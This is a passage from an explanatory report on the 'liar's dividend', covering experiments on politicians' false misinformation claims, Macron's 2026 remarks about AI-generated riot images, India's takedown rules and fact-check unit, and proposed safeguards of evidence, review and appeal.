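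The main experimental evidence comes from five experiments by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natalia Bueno, which Williamson summarises in *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*. In 2021 and 2022, more than 15,000 American adults learned about a real scandal in which a politician had said something embarrassing. Some then read a false claim by the politician that the story was misinformation. In one version the politician said that nobody can know what is true these days, and in another the politician blamed opponents.

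Both versions of the misinformation claim worked about equally well, even among supporters of the other party. In one experiment, around 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a claim of misinformation. Claiming misinformation also worked better than apologising, but only marginally better than denying the story. An official who wants to discredit a true report may therefore gain almost as much from an ordinary denial as from blaming AI.

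The claims did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal. Some people seem to have treated them as a reason to keep supporting the politician without changing their minds about what had happened. A survey that measured only belief could miss this benefit to the politician.

False claims of misinformation mostly failed when people saw the scandal on video, but the experiments took place before convincing AI video became common, and they tested individual politicians, not ministries or police forces. In a supplementary test, a statement debunking the false claim removed the benefit to the politician, so independent fact-checkers can help if they have access to the evidence. Wang and Huang's work on false denials suggests that an official caught in such a lie may face consequences later.

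### Macron and the riot pictures

On 17 October 2026, French protests over education and living costs turned into widespread riots. President Trump blamed migrants, and on 20 October Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said France had given in to an invasion by Islamic extremists, according to AFP's Japanese news service (AFPBB News' *マクロン氏、仏暴動を自らの選挙運動に利用する外国首脳を非難*, 2026).

President Emmanuel Macron replied in Qatar the next day. "We've seen AI-generated images depicting scenes that never actually happened in France," he said, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Macron blasts 'stupid' claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (2026). He also said it was completely false that hordes of migrants and Islamists had invaded the country. He did not say which images he meant or how he knew they were fake.

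Fakes were circulating. Full Fact published *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) on the day Macron spoke. Fact-checkers at the Australian news agency AAP also concluded that the picture was AI-generated (Summers, *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*) and examined several videos (Lee and Summers, *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*). The table gives four of their findings.

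| What the posts claimed to show | What it was | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An elderly couple whom rioters had stripped and robbed | AI-generated picture | An invisible AI watermark |
| Migrants hanging flags on the Eiffel Tower | AI-generated video | Signs of AI found by Meta's detection tool, and details that don't match the real tower |
| Looters in a French sports shop | Genuine video from Los Angeles, November 2023 | American news reports from the time |
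| Street sellers with looted goods | Genuine video from Madrid | A copy on X five days before the riots |

The riots were real, and genuine footage of them spread alongside the fakes. Loupia (2026) reports in *Pancartes truffées de fautes, Panthère rose, personnes âgées dénudées* that elected politicians and a police union shared AI images of the protests without checking them.

Macron's defenders can point out that he was right that fakes existed and had reason to worry about foreign accounts. *Comment des acteurs étrangers ont attisé la colère autour des manifestations* (Saillofest, 2026) describes a quantitative study that found foreign actors had amplified anger online. Macron did not blame foreigners for the riots themselves, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Krise in Frankreich* (2026).

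Popular AI objects that an unspecific accusation can also cast doubt on genuine recordings. It accepts that this doesn't prove Macron dismissed real footage as fake, and nothing in the reports of his remarks shows him doing so. The episode is therefore a poor example of the liar's dividend, but a better one of how an official can make that tactic easier for others. A police officer filmed hitting a protester that weekend, for example, could have repeated the president's words to cast doubt on the footage.

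Macron could have named the picture of the couple, since Loupia's article had discussed it two days earlier. He would also have done better to separate the pictures from the dispute about who rioted. Migrants may have taken part even if a video of them is fake, and genuine footage of looting doesn't show that they were responsible.

Officials also need to be precise about AI. Two of the four items in the table were real videos from other places, so calling them AI-generated would have been a new falsehood. Meta's tool looks for signs that someone created or edited a video with AI. People sometimes use AI to sharpen genuine pictures, so a watermark alone may not prove that an event never happened.

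Fact-checkers also noted finding no official or credible reports of the attack on the couple. That is sensible supporting evidence, but it depends on officials reporting what they know. If a police force hid an attack, its silence could make a genuine picture look fake.

### Correction and removal in India

A government that can order posts taken down has more power over a dispute than one that can only reply to them. In February 2026, India gave platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official notice. News On AIR's *Govt debunks article claiming content blocks surged during Delhi protests* (2026) reports that in August the government's PIB fact-check unit called an article about that rule misleading. The article claimed that Meta had automated its blocking to meet the deadline and that blocks had surged during protests in Delhi.

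PIB said that states, not the central government, sent around 82% of the web addresses submitted for removal between March and July. It also said that most of the unlawful content reported by the government's cybercrime centre over the past two years involved international financial fraud, child sexual abuse material, or offences against women and children.

These figures support part of the government's case. Thirty-six hours is too long to leave abuse material online, and a post on X has collected about 80% of its reposts within 16 hours, according to the earlier estimates. A three-hour limit is far more useful for plainly illegal content.

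But the figures don't refute the article. A five-month total can hide a surge during a few weeks of protest, and the states' share doesn't show whether Meta automated its decisions. "Most" is also consistent with many notices about political posts. News On AIR gives the total as "over two URLs", evidently a misprint, so its readers can't tell how large the programme is. PIB could have settled the question about the surge by publishing daily counts for Delhi by type of offence. Without them, readers have only the government's word that an article criticising it is "misleading".

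The three-hour limit also risks pushing platforms to delete lawful posts. Keeping such a post may expose a platform to legal trouble, while deleting it usually only annoys a user. With so little time to decide, the safest course is to delete first, and automation makes that easy.

India tried to link official corrections to the removal of online posts. Under a 2023 rule, platforms risked losing their legal protection for users' posts if they left up content about the central government's business that an official fact-check unit had identified as fake, false or misleading. The government gave this role to the Press Information Bureau's fact-check unit in March 2024, and the Supreme Court suspended the appointment a day later. That September, the Bombay High Court struck down the rule in a case brought by the comedian Kunal Kamra and others.

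The government had argued that the rule covered only facts about its own work, not opinion or satire, and that platforms could add a disclaimer instead of deleting a post. Kamra and the other challengers said the rule made the government the judge of claims about itself. Two judges had split over the rule in January 2024. The third judge, who decided the case, found that it violated constitutional guarantees of equality and free speech and that its key terms were too vague. PIB's unit could still publish fact-checks, but the ruling removed the legal threat behind them.

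The courts have been more willing to uphold the government's powers to have content removed. In September 2025 the Karnataka High Court rejected X's challenge to Sahyog, a government portal for sending takedown notices to platforms.

### Evidence, review and appeal

The easiest safeguard is to publish the evidence with each denial. Popular AI suggests that an official who calls footage fake should name the clip, give a method that others can repeat and correct the claim if it is wrong. This would have taken Macron a sentence or two. Institutions can't always publish the evidence, because it may identify a victim or endanger a trial. In those cases, the institution could show it to a judge or an independent reviewer and say that it has done so.

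Outside reviewers can check a sample of denials afterwards, even if they can't examine every one within two hours. The ministry in the earlier calculation issued 148 denials in a month, four of them wrong. If reviewers rechecked 20 at random, they would have about a 44% chance of finding at least one of the four. If they did this every month and the error rate stayed the same, the chance of finding at least one wrong denial within six months would be about 97%. They should also recheck every denial that clears the ministry of wrongdoing, since a random sample could easily miss the few that matter most politically. The reviewers would need access to the ministry's records and the right to publish what they find.

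People whose posts a ministry has called false should be able to appeal, and the ministry should attach any successful appeal to its original statement. Appeals help less when a post has been removed. If a platform deletes a post after three hours, the post loses more than half of its likely reposts. Restoring it two days later recovers very little of that audience, because people have lost interest. Appeals against removal therefore have to be decided nearly as fast as the removal itself, and few courts could do that.

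From the start, the office that writes corrections shouldn't have the power to order deletions, and a finding that a post is false shouldn't be enough to delete it. Readers can then compare the post with the correction and judge for themselves. However, a false post that stays up will keep spreading, even with a visible note.

If someone posts the address of a mosque for a crowd to attack, as people feared after Southport, police should be able to ask for the post's immediate removal for inciting violence, even if everything it says about the suspect is true.
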